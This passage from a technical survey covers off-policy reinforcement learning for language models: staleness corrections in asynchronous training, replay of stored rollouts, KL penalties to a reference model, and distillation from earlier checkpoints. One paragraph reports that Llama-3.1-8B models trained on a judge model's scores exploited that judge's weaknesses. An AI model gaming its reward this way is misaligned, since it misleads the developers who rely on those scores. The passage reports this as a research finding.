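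Clipping helped when Kang and colleagues kept the old advantages, because it blocked some updates like the one in this example. It hurt once they recomputed the advantages. If the student had moved only from 0.30 to 0.45, it would still need to move further, but clipping would discard the token because the ratio would be 1.5. On AIME 2025, each doubling of staleness lowered the score by about 3.7 points with old advantages and no clipping, and by about 1.9 points with recomputed advantages and clipping. Recomputing without clipping gave the most stable results, and M2PO didn't improve on it.

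Recomputing can't supply a teacher score that the system didn't store. Suppose the system kept scores for only "12" and "14", the old student's two most likely tokens, and the current student gives "7" a probability of 0.40. A loss that uses only the stored tokens leaves out "7", so 40% of the student's probability at this point gets no direct correction. Reweighting "12" and "14" doesn't help, because the teacher's score for "7" could be high or low. The trainer would have to run the large teacher again to get that score.

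Storing tokens drawn at random from the old student, along with their probabilities, works better. If the old student gave "7" a probability of 0.05, that token will appear in 5% of draws, each time with a weight of 0.40/0.05, or 8. This gives the right update on average but makes individual updates noisy. Drawing 16 tokens at each position raises the chance of including "7" to 56%. The extra draws are practical in distillation because the teacher can score each token immediately, whereas an answer checker would need a complete solution for each one. In the experiments, four draws were clearly better than one, and 16 or 64 did about as well as four.

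Students trained with 64 draws and the full asynchronous system matched or beat synchronously trained ones on AIME 2024. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 25.0% with both methods but trained 1.7 times as fast asynchronously. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 28.6% with asynchronous training, compared with 26.6% with synchronous training, and trained 1.9 times as fast.

These corrections apply to the choice of the next token after a given prefix. The old student's rollouts still determine which prefixes the current student trains on, with either direction of KL.

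### How set-up faults can change the ranking

Pan shows how easily a faulty experiment can make one correction look better than another. Pan tested SAN, a new method that doesn't need the old model's probabilities. It gives less weight to tokens that are improbable under the current model compared with the rest of the solution. With new weights loaded every 64 updates, all nine runs with SAN or its variants beat all six baseline runs, three of which used capped importance weights.

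A mistake in the launch script had affected the comparison by overwriting the setting for the order of the training problems, but only in the runs with capped weights, so three supposedly different runs had used the same order. After Pan fixed this, the SAN methods led capped weights by an average of 0.9 points, and capped weights won on one of the three orders. With new weights every 96 updates and twice the learning rate, capped weights reached 83.7% and a variant of SAN reached 73.3%, in a single run of each.

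The repeated batches in Pan's replay queue had also exaggerated SAN's advantage, but SAN still led after the queue was fixed, with 75–77% accuracy compared with 67–68% for training with capped weights. Pan also found that the code for two SAN variants didn't match their written formulas, so differences between the variants couldn't be attributed to the feature they were meant to test.

This does not prove that the other papers contain similar mistakes. Pan checked several published studies and found that their corrected baselines did compare the current model with the one that generated the rollouts. Still, developers should look beyond a good final score. Pan recommends recording which batch each update used, comparing methods run by run on the same data order, checking the code against its formula, and finding where the baseline breaks down.

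### Whether the reported limits can be compared

The largest staleness figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the papers measure staleness differently.

| Source and method | Staleness reported | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, M2PO | 256 | Updates since the model wrote the rollouts |
| Huang and colleagues, VCPO | 128 | The maximum lag in updates; many rollouts may be newer |
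| Tian and colleagues, Mu-GRPO | 1,024 | Updates between new sets of rollouts, so the average lag is about 512 |
| Hu and colleagues, COPC | 64 | Training steps by which the generating model lags |
| Li and colleagues, PACE | 8 | A limit on outstanding work, which individual rollouts can exceed |
| Kang and colleagues, AsyncOPD | 64 | Training batches of four updates each, or 256 updates |

The learning rates, models, tasks and batch sizes also differ. Kang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which sums to about 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ over 256 updates. For 128 of Huang and colleagues' updates, the sum is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, or one sixth as much, and VCPO lowers the rate further when the data are unreliable. It would help if researchers reported the KL divergence between the current model and the one that wrote the rollouts, along with the result of training on fresh rollouts in the same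 system.

M2PO is the best test of how well these limits carry over to other systems, because several groups have tried it. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, it nearly matched or beat ordinary GRPO with 1,024 updates between new rollouts. It recovered only part of the loss in Li and colleagues' system, and it collapsed at a lag of 12 in Huang and colleagues' system. A developer therefore can't assume that a limit published for one system is safe for another.

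Corrections also don't fully remove the harm from staleness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 4, 8 and 16 updates per set of rollouts. Their correction, selective importance sampling, improved accuracy at all three settings, but accuracy still fell as the number of updates rose. The method randomly accepts some old tokens as if the current model had written them, and is more likely to accept those whose probability has risen most. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and the rest keep their importance ratios. The accepted tokens alone follow the current model's distribution, but the full weighted set doesn't. If a token's ratio is 1.8 and no other token's is higher, the method always accepts it and gives it a weight of 1 instead of 1.8. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the weights less extreme, as clipping does.

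Tian and colleagues found a similar limit when they kept the number of updates at 4,096 and varied how often they generated new rollouts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 47.3% with new rollouts every 512 updates, 48.0% every 1,024, 46.1% every 2,048, and 45.7% with a single set for the whole run. But when they fixed the set of rollouts instead, 1,259 small updates gave 44.2% and 157 larger ones gave 41.9%, so extra training on old data can be worthwhile when generating more would take too much compute.

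The amount of staleness a developer needs to tolerate depends on the system. Huang and colleagues found no further gain in speed beyond a lag of about 10 updates, because at that point their machines no longer had to wait for one another. Tolerating a lag of 128 updates was useful only as a safety margin. Mu-GRPO benefits from much longer gaps because its machines alternate between generating and training, and each switch takes time.

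## Replay: storing past outputs and training on them again

Unlike the lag in asynchronous systems, replay is the deliberate reuse of old rollouts, including ones the model has already trained on. A system with no lag can therefore still train on text from hundreds of updates ago. Its developer decides how old the text may get, how much of each batch old text can make up, and which rollouts to reuse.

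Reusing a rollout saves the compute needed to generate another one, and it preserves rare successes. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and makes eight attempts each time the problem comes up, it finds a solution about one time in 13. Ordinary GRPO trains on that solution once and deletes it. Storing rollouts can also preserve variety by keeping methods that the model has stopped using. But old rollouts also contain the earlier model's habits and mistakes, and their importance ratios may be far from 1.

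### Old samples in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes training a chat model in rounds. In each round, the latest 70-billion-parameter version wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the next version trained on those. Training only on recent output caused damage, which Meta's developers used replay to repair.

Up to the third version, training used only samples from the version immediately before. The model kept improving overall but lost some abilities. For example, the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Later rounds added the best samples from all earlier rounds, which reportedly fixed the problem and considerably improved performance.

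They give no figures for this and noticed the loss by reading the model's output, so the case is only an anecdote. But it fits the experiments in which accumulating synthetic data did less harm than replacing it.

### What goes out of date in a store

A stored item can go out of date in several ways, and a trainer can renew some items more easily than others.

| Stored item | What goes out of date | Can the trainer renew it? |
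|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Its difficulty for the model | Yes, by having the current model answer it |
| Output | Its resemblance to what the model would write now | Only by generating a new one |
| Reward from an answer checker | Nothing | No need |
| Score from a learned judge | The standard, if the judge has changed | Yes, by running the new judge |
| Advantage | The average reward behind it | Only by generating a new group of answers |
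| Value estimate | The prediction of how an attempt will end | Yes, by running the latest critic |
| Writer's token probabilities | Nothing, since they record how the text arose | It shouldn't, because the importance ratio needs the old values |
| Teacher's token probabilities | The target, if the teacher has changed | Yes, by running the new teacher on the text |

Storing only prompts avoids most of these problems. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes a method for models that learn one task after another. It fills up to half of each batch with prompts from earlier tasks. The current model generates all the answers and a checker scores them, so the model never trains on old answers. However, the method doesn't reduce the computation spent on generation.

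Another approach is relabelling, which keeps the old input and replaces its label. Schrittwieser and colleagues (2020) did this with MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. In a variant called MuZero Reanalyze, the program uses its latest network to search positions from old games again. The new search usually finds better moves, and its results served as the move targets in 80% of updates. The new labels aren't stale, but the positions still come from games that an older network played.

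Relabelling can also add information that didn't exist when the trainer stored the item. In dark experience replay, the trainer stores images with the scores an image classifier gave each class, and later trains the classifier to reproduce those scores. If the trainer stored a picture of a cat before the classifier had learned about tigers, the stored scores contain nothing useful about tigers. X-DER (Boschini and colleagues, 2022) extends the method by filling in the missing scores from the current network.

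GRPO's advantages are much harder to update. Suppose the trainer stored eight attempts at a problem and only one was correct, which gives that one an advantage of 2.65. If the model now solves the problem half the time, the same solution in a new group would get an advantage of about 1. Finding the updated value requires generating a new group, which replay is meant to avoid.

### Lessons from Atari

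Experience replay dates from work by Lin in 1992, and became standard after DeepMind used it in 2015 to train DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Fedus and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, separated the settings that determine how old the data get. The replay ratio is the number of updates per new step of play. The age of the oldest policy is the number of updates since the program collected the oldest item in the store. The two are connected by

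$$\text{age of oldest policy}=\text{size of store}\times\text{replay ratio}.$$

In a common set-up, the store holds a million steps and the model is updated once every four new steps, so the oldest data come from 250,000 updates ago. Fedus and colleagues found that Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, generally learned better when the store was larger, or when a store of the same size held younger data. Younger data didn't help in some games where rewards are very rare, perhaps because the program needed to keep its few successes.

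These programs can use such old data because they learn how good an action is in a given situation, which depends much less on which model chose it. GRPO instead adjusts the probabilities of the model's own choices, and the average reward it subtracts is the right baseline only for the model that made those choices. Replay buffers for language models therefore tend to keep data for a much shorter time.

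### Replaying a finished run

The most direct way to reuse old successes is to finish one training run, then start another that also trains on the first run's best outputs. In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning for 400 steps. The trained model then wrote 64 answers to each question, and they stored the correct ones. In a second run, the model made 16 new attempts at each question, and they added two of the stored solutions to each group of attempts.

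The stored solutions make the biggest difference on questions the model can't yet solve. If all 16 new attempts fail, GRPO normally provides no learning signal. Adding two correct stored solutions gives each of them an advantage of 2.83 and each failure an advantage of −0.35. If all 16 attempts succeed, adding the stored solutions has no effect because all the rewards are still equal.

The second run reached the first run's best AIME 2024 score after 135 steps instead of 380. Its best score was 39.9%, compared with 38.2% for the first run. The best score on AIME 2025 rose from 19.8% to 22.3%, and accuracy on AMC 2023 from 77.0% to 82.2%. Storing failed attempts as well didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mistakes vary too much between models and stages of training for old ones to be informative.

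The comparison excludes the 400 steps of the first run and the 64 answers per question. With these included, RLEP used more than twice as much compute as the baseline. Training the baseline for longer might not have closed the gap, since its accuracy had levelled off, but other uses of the same compute might have.

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every rollout from 1,000 steps of training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems with MaxRL, a method related to GRPO that gives hard problems more weight. They then replayed the run from the original model, repeating the same updates on the saved rollouts in the same order. This should have reproduced the run, but accuracy on MATH-500 rose briefly and then fell to almost zero by step 100. With capped importance ratios, the replay followed the original run until about step 600,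 but then its accuracy also dropped sharply.

Their explanation is that tiny numerical differences between the two runs grow. For one problem, let $\pi$ be the model that wrote the saved solutions, $p$ the fraction that were right, $\pi^+$ the distribution of the right ones and $\hat\pi$ the model now in training. Leaving out the weight for each problem, the average update is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r-p)\,\nabla\ln\hat\pi(y)\big]=p\,\nabla\big[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,\hat\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big].$$

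The term with $\pi^+$ pulls the model towards the right solutions. The other term, which comes from subtracting the average reward, pushes it away from the model that wrote the text. When the model trains on text it has just generated, the two models are identical and this push is zero. Once they differ slightly, each update can make them differ more.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$ instead of increasing it. Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on all the saved rollouts in order, both right and wrong, without rewards. On each of four benchmarks, it stayed within about a percentage point of the original run on average. Fine-tuning on only the last batch of 4,096 rollouts recovered nearly all of the final performance on both maths and logic puzzles. A much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, needed the last 50 batches.

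They also replayed the batches in reverse order. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, when the model was training on batches from the end of the original run, then fell back to about 57% as the batches got older. So whether old text helps depends largely on whether the model that generated it was better or worse than the model training on it. RLEP's stored solutions came from a model at the end of its training, so for much of the second run the model was learning from a more advanced version of itself.

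### Replaying during a run

Most replay buffers work within a single run, where the stored text usually comes from a weaker version of the model, so the trainer has to be selective about which outputs to train on again.

*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores correct solutions and favours questions that the model gets right about half the time. For each question, it uses the stored solution with the lowest entropy under the current model. A question leaves the store once the model solves it in every attempt. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 45.3% to 48.3%.

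Half of the questions in each batch come from the store, and each of these has one old solution and seven new attempts, so only one rollout in 16 is old. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the choice of questions. Raising the share of stored questions to 75% made the model worse than one trained on fresh data alone. Making the method's preference for questions of medium difficulty either stronger or weaker cut the improvement from 3 points to about 1.

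Zhan and colleagues chose low-entropy solutions to keep out lucky successes, where faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. Once a lucky solution passes the answer checker, replay can train the model on it many times. Zhan and colleagues saw models putting invalid code blocks into maths solutions and traced this to high-entropy solutions in the store. In *ROSS*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) try to avoid training on faulty reasoning by having a language model mark the parts of each successful rollout worth imitating, then training the final checkpoint on only those parts.

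*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park et al., 2026) stores each rollout separately and deletes it after 10 training steps. Replay favours rollouts with large advantages, such as the only success in a group of failures, and each batch contains one old rollout for every two fresh ones. In single runs with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 16.6% with the 10-step limit, 15.3% with a 60-step limit and 15.8% for GRPO without replay. Even with the 60-step limit, less than 1% of the importance ratios on old text were extreme enough to be clipped, so ratios close to 1 don't guarantee that old text is harmless.

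*DyJR* (2026) describes a method that reuses successes from the last eight training steps. It adds 512 of them to 4,096 new attempts, not to reward the model for them but only to penalise it for moving away from the probabilities it originally gave them. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 34.1% on six maths benchmarks with this method, compared with 29.8% with GRPO. Accuracy was lower with longer limits, at 32.9% for 16 steps and 30.9% for 64. However, when the method stored successes only from problems that the model had solved in every attempt, extending the limit from 8 steps to 32 raised accuracy from 30.4% to 31.3%. A short limit is therefore best only if there are enough recent successes to fill the store.

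*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* uses a gradual limit instead. Its method, FreshPER, samples rollouts in proportion to a power of their priority, which is

$$\text{priority}=|\text{reward}|\times e^{-\text{age}/\tau}$$

plus a small constant that keeps zero-reward rollouts in play. With the usual $\tau$ of 500, a rollout keeps 37% of its priority after 500 steps. On a task where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to search for answers to questions, peak accuracy was 50.8% without replay, 33.6% with priorities that ignored age, and 74.2% with FreshPER. Replay that ignored age did worse than no replay on all seven main tasks. The best $\tau$ varied from task to task. On a box-pushing puzzle, a $\tau$ of 500 gave a score of 2.30, while 1,500 gave −0.90, the same as ignoring age.

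### What replay gains for the same compute

The table compares these methods with training on fresh data alone.

| Source and method | Age limit | Old rollouts | Gain | Cost compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, RLEP | None; an earlier run supplies them | 2 in 18 | 1.7 points on AIME 2024 | An extra 400-step run, plus 64 answers per question |
| Zhan and colleagues, ExGRPO | No fixed limit | 1 in 16 | 3.0 points over six maths tests | Slightly fewer new rollouts |
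| Yoo and colleagues | 10 steps | 1 in 3 | 1.7 points over five maths tests (4B model) | 1.29 times the training compute |
| *DyJR* | 8 steps | 1 in 9 | 4.3 points over six maths tests | An eighth more rollouts to train on |
| FreshPER | Gradual | 2 replay updates per round | 3.7 points on AIME | Two extra updates per round |

The age limits aren't directly comparable, because a "step" can include many updates. In *DyJR* each step has 36, so rollouts can be almost 300 updates old. None of these methods generates more text per step than its baseline during the replay run, but most train on more text, so part of the gain could come from extra training.

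Yoo and colleagues checked this for their 4-billion-parameter model by comparing the two methods after training on the same number of tokens. Replay still led by 0.75 points in average accuracy on four competition sets, and by 2.5 points in the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts. It had used only 86% as many training prompts by then. But the evidence is fairly weak. In the main comparison, the standard deviation between the three replay runs was 2.25 points, more than the 1.7-point gain, and a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain.

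Park and Chang (2026), in *Headroom-Drift Replay*, compared replay with generating more fresh rollouts. Their method prioritizes groups of rollouts from which the model still has a lot to learn, and rejects any group whose token probabilities have changed too much, whatever its age. On questions that required web-style searches, ordinary GRPO averaged 32.0%, GRPO with 50% more fresh rollouts averaged 32.1%, and GRPO with replay averaged 35.8%. Replay took 166 seconds per step, compared with 197 for generating the extra rollouts, because fresh rollouts require time-consuming searches. However, replaying the most recent groups did almost as well, at 35.5%.

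Their maths results are harder to interpret. They report an average of 31.2% for simple replay, well below the 33.6% for GRPO and the 35.3% for their own method, but the five benchmark scores they list for it average 35.5%. Either the average or some of the scores must be wrong. If the scores are right, simple replay matched their method in average accuracy. Its rate of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts was only 45%, compared with 55% for GRPO, which suggests that repeating recent rollouts made the model's answers less varied.

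ExGRPO had the opposite effect in the same experiments. Average accuracy was 2.2 points lower than with GRPO, but the model solved 59% of problems at least once. In *DyJR*'s experiments, average accuracy was 2.8 points higher with ExGRPO than with GRPO, and 2.0 points higher with RLEP. The benefits of replay evidently depend on the model, the training set-up, and whether a developer cares more about typical answers or the best of many.

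### Using old text to preserve variety

*DyJR*'s penalty aims to keep alternative solutions available without pushing the model to repeat them. If $u$ is the importance ratio of a stored token, the penalty is

$$f(u)=u\ln u-(u+1)\ln\frac{u+1}{2}.$$

The penalty is zero if the token's probability hasn't changed, and it grows if the probability rises or falls. Its gradient with respect to the token's log probability is $u\ln\frac{2u}{u+1}$. A negative gradient means that training pushes the probability back up. The gradient is −0.20 for a token that has lost half its probability, but only −0.006 for one that has lost 99.9%. The penalty can therefore protect a token that is losing probability but can hardly restore one that has lost almost all of it, which may be another reason why recent text works best.

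To measure variety, a language model sorted solutions to 50 maths problems by strategy. Over 16 attempts, the original model used at least two strategies, including ones that led to wrong answers, on 78% of the problems. This fell to 12% after GRPO but only to 58% with *DyJR*. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) proposes a more selective rule that replays a stored success only where training has made its tokens less likely than under the original model.

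A trainer can also keep just the beginning of an old rollout. In *Thinking Seeds*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026) had an earlier checkpoint write the first half of each solution and the final checkpoint finish it. On hard benchmarks, with eight or more attempts per problem, the pair solved more problems than the final checkpoint alone. The earlier checkpoint evidently still started solutions in useful ways that the final one had largely stopped using.

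They then applied this in training by having the current model continue from the opening of a rollout generated a few training steps earlier, so that it trains from positions it might no longer reach by itself. On LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 48.6% with ordinary training, 50.2% when trained on both the old openings and its own continuations, and 52.2% when trained only on the continuations. Each step took 10–20% longer than in ordinary training.

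## Earlier checkpoints as teachers of lost abilities

Training a model on one skill often damages another. An old checkpoint may still have the damaged skill, as the earlier model in *Thinking Seeds* did. A developer who saved that checkpoint can use it as a teacher because it predates the damage. In most of the methods below, the current student writes the text and the old checkpoint supplies only the labels.

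### A penalty for moving away from a reference

The mildest use of an old checkpoint is to slow the loss down. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and penalises the model for moving away from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective as

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

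where $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), GRPO's penalty gives each token the model generates a push of $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, the push is $+9\beta$. If it has risen from 0.1 to 0.9, the push is only $-0.89\beta$. The penalty therefore resists losses much more strongly than gains. However, it applies only to tokens the model still generates and only on the training prompts, so a penalty computed on maths problems protects the model's poetry only indirectly.

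The penalty also blocks some improvements. The policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy solves it 96% of the time with $\beta=0.1$, but only 0.7% of the time with $\beta=0.5$. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that this dependence on the reference does not fade with longer training.

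A more selective penalty interferes less with learning. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the penalty only to tokens with an advantage of exactly zero, where the reward doesn't push the model in any direction. The method also trains the model on the original model's answers to about 2,500 general prompts per round, which protects abilities that the main training doesn't exercise. The reference is always the original model. If it were updated every round, the model could lose a little ability each time, and the losses could add up.

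The penalty does little to stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a judge model, without a penalty and with penalties of four different strengths. Scores from a stronger judge showed that all the resulting models exploited the first judge's weaknesses to a similar extent. The penalty limits how far a model moves from the reference, but the reference contains no information about which changes are bad.

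### Resetting the reference

In long runs, the penalty can grow until it outweighs the reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), part of Nvidia's work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), reports that the penalty kept the model's outputs varied and training stable, but that updates shrank as the penalty came to dominate the loss. Nvidia's researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser.

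In the example with $\beta=0.5$, the best policy raised the success rate from 0.1% to 0.7%. If that policy becomes the next reference, the new best policy succeeds 5% of the time, and two more rounds raise the rate to 29% and then 75%. After $n$ fully converged rounds, the result is the same as the best policy for the original reference with a penalty of $\beta/n$.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), weakening the penalty by dividing $\beta$ by the round number worked better than keeping $\beta$ constant, but not as well as resetting the reference. The paper's explanation is that the new reference keeps the model near outputs found to be good in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original model doesn't.

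The same problem arises in DPO, which also relies on a reference. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduces TR-DPO, which either copies the current model into the reference at intervals or blends it in at every step, as with the moving-average teachers described earlier. With ordinary DPO, the model became more likely to write responses unlike those in its training data, but with TR-DPO the probability of such responses fell and that of the preferred responses rose.

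A reset has a drawback, because the new reference has lost the same abilities as the model. If the model's poetry has got worse, the penalty now discourages it from moving away from that worse poetry. Some developers drop the penalty and repair the damage later. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, set the penalty to zero throughout reinforcement learning, then used earlier checkpoints to recover lost abilities.

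### Repairing the damage afterwards

A trainer can restore a lost ability by using a checkpoint that still has it as the teacher for distillation. The student answers a prompt, and each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, as in AsyncOPD. This is nearly the same calculation as the penalty. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* noted that in a program that already has the penalty, swapping the reference for the teacher can take as little as one changed line.

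An AI company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. This damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, which IF-eval measures with requests such as keeping to a word limit. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Questions about company documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
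| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70:30 model after distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the 70:30 model had lost on IF-eval. The company knowledge score rose too, by five points, although the teacher had almost no knowledge of the documents. The teacher never scored answers about them, so distillation had little chance to overwrite what the student had learned, and better instruction following may have helped the student express that knowledge. The table covers only one model, so part of the rise could be noise.

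The company also tried to prevent the loss. The chat data in the mixture was the original model's own answers, but no proportion of it preserved the full IF-eval score. When the company used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its original behaviour.

Even fine-tuning Qwen3-32B only on its own samples reduced its IF-eval score at every practical learning rate. The model can learn only sampling noise from these samples, but the noise in each batch changes the model slightly, so the stored samples no longer come from the current model. In on-policy distillation, the student generates new text as it trains, and training it toward a fixed teacher corrects these random changes.

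The method works only if the student still sometimes produces the lost behaviour, because the teacher can only score text the student generates. Thinking Machines Lab recommends ordinary fine-tuning first if the student lacks the behaviour entirely.

### Repair between training stages

Developers often train a model in stages, such as reasoning, then conversation, then work with software tools. The final checkpoint from each stage can later serve as a teacher. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage".

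The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final training stage called on-policy cross-stage distillation, in which the teachers are the last checkpoints of the earlier fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning stages. The prompts come from the teachers' training sets, and the advantage is the log ratio given above. The trainer no longer needs a large group of answers to each prompt to calculate an average reward, because the teacher scores every answer directly.

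Yang and colleagues' Nemotron-Cascade 2, a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model, went through a similar repair partway through its training. They had found that reinforcement learning could shorten the model's reasoning and damage its maths, while training on human preferences could weaken instruction following. They chose three teachers:

- For maths, the teacher was the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning.
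- For human preferences, it was a separate branch from that checkpoint, trained with a reward model.
- For instruction following, tool use and science questions, it was a checkpoint from the reinforcement-learning stages just completed.

In a test with only maths prompts, distillation raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, matching the teacher. GRPO reached 91.0% in 25 steps. On the harder prompts in ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while training directly on human preferences reached 80.7 after 160 steps. The 52 steps exclude the training of the preference teacher, so the comparison shows only how quickly a student can copy a skill the teacher already has.

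### Recovering what one run has lost

A model can also lose abilities during a single training run. Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the best validation score and discard the rest. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined what the discarded checkpoints could do. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and tested 100 checkpoints on the same held-out questions.

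The final checkpoint solved 2,808 questions, but 4,553 questions, or 62% more, were each solved by at least three checkpoints. In four other kinds of task, the best checkpoint also solved fewer problems than the checkpoints did combined.

Not all of this gap comes from abilities the model once had reliably. If each checkpoint had an independent 5% chance of solving a question, there would be an 88% chance that at least three of the 100 solved it. The checkpoints always chose the most likely token, so sampling added no randomness, but small changes in the weights can still change an answer. A fairer comparison would have given the final checkpoint many attempts too.

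Bian and colleagues' method turns the old checkpoints into a pool of frozen teachers. The student starts as the best checkpoint, and training repeats these steps:

1. The trainer finds the validation questions that the student gets wrong and counts how many of them each old checkpoint solves. The checkpoint with the highest weighted count becomes the teacher for a fixed number of updates.
2. On each training problem, the student and the teacher make the same number of attempts. The trainer keeps the problem only if the teacher succeeds more often.
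3. From those problems, the trainer keeps only the student's failed attempts.
4. The teacher supplies probabilities for the tokens that the student wrote, but not for search results or other text from outside.
5. The trainer tests the student again and updates the weights of the validation questions.

Every question starts with a weight of 1. Its weight drops to 0 once the student solves it, and rises, up to a limit, if neither the student nor the current teacher can solve it. Suppose checkpoint A solves 40 of the student's missed questions and checkpoint B solves 35, with 15 in common. A teaches first because its total weight is higher. If the student learns nothing from A, and the 20 questions that only B solves rise to a weight of 1.5 each, B's total becomes 45 while A's stays at 40, so B takes over.

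| Task | Model | GRPO | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven question-answering tests with search | Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| The same seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.8 | 46.2 |
| The same seven tests | Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 50.4 |
| Maths with a Python interpreter | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | Qwen2.5-3B | 71.8 | 75.0 |
| Simulated science tasks (SciWorld) | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 18.0 |
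| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | Qwen2.5-3B | 88.5 | 91.0 |

The gains on the search tests were between 2.6 and 7.4 points, but not every score improved. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 35.8% to 34.3% on one of the seven tests, and its success on household tasks that involved heating something fell from 96% to 92%.

Bian and colleagues then compared Qwen3-4B's results on 2,000 validation questions before and after distillation. After distillation, the model solved 60 questions it had previously missed and missed 45 it had previously solved, raising its accuracy from 55.25% to 56.0%. If gains and losses were equally likely, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in six. Bian and colleagues had also used these questions to choose the teachers and the student checkpoint to examine, so the separate test sets provide better evidence that the method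 works. The 45 losses nevertheless show that it removes some abilities while restoring others.

Each of the 60 recovered questions had been solved by at least one old checkpoint. The most accurate old checkpoint scored 54.9% and solved 57 of the questions that the distilled student still missed, while a checkpoint from halfway through the run scored only 52.75% but solved 78 of them. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that a higher score isn't enough, and that a teacher must offer something the student hasn't already learned.

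The method needs a lot of extra generation. If one in ten of the student's attempts passes the filters, the trainer has to generate 20 attempts for each one it uses, ten from the student and ten from the teacher. The old checkpoints need no more training, but the developer has to store and test them.

### How many old models to keep

A developer who adds skills one after another may not be able to keep every old checkpoint. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) tested how much a developer can discard. The student, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, learned logic, maths, code, safety and instruction following in that order, each from a different expert. Qiu then tested it on 14 benchmarks.

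In the simplest method, the student learned from the five experts in turn. In the replay method, Qiu mixed in prompts from earlier subjects. The student generated new answers to them, and the model from the end of the previous stage scored the tokens. Unlike most of the replay methods described earlier, this one keeps old prompts but no old answers. In the recovery method, Qiu saved a snapshot after every stage and used all five as teachers at the end, each for the subject of its stage. For comparison, Qiu also ran joint training, in which the student learned from all five experts at once.

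| Method | Old models needed | Training steps | Average score | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert after another | None | 104 | 42.9 | 36.3 |
| Replay, fixed total per stage | The previous one | 132 | 46.7 | 36.3 |
| Replay, fixed amount per subject | The previous one | 174 | 49.0 | 35.1 |
| Recovery at the end | All five snapshots | 139 | 48.6 | 35.4 |
| Replay (fixed total), then recovery | The previous one, then all five | 167 | 49.1 | 35.3 |
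| Joint training | All five experts at once | 208 | 49.0 | 34.7 |

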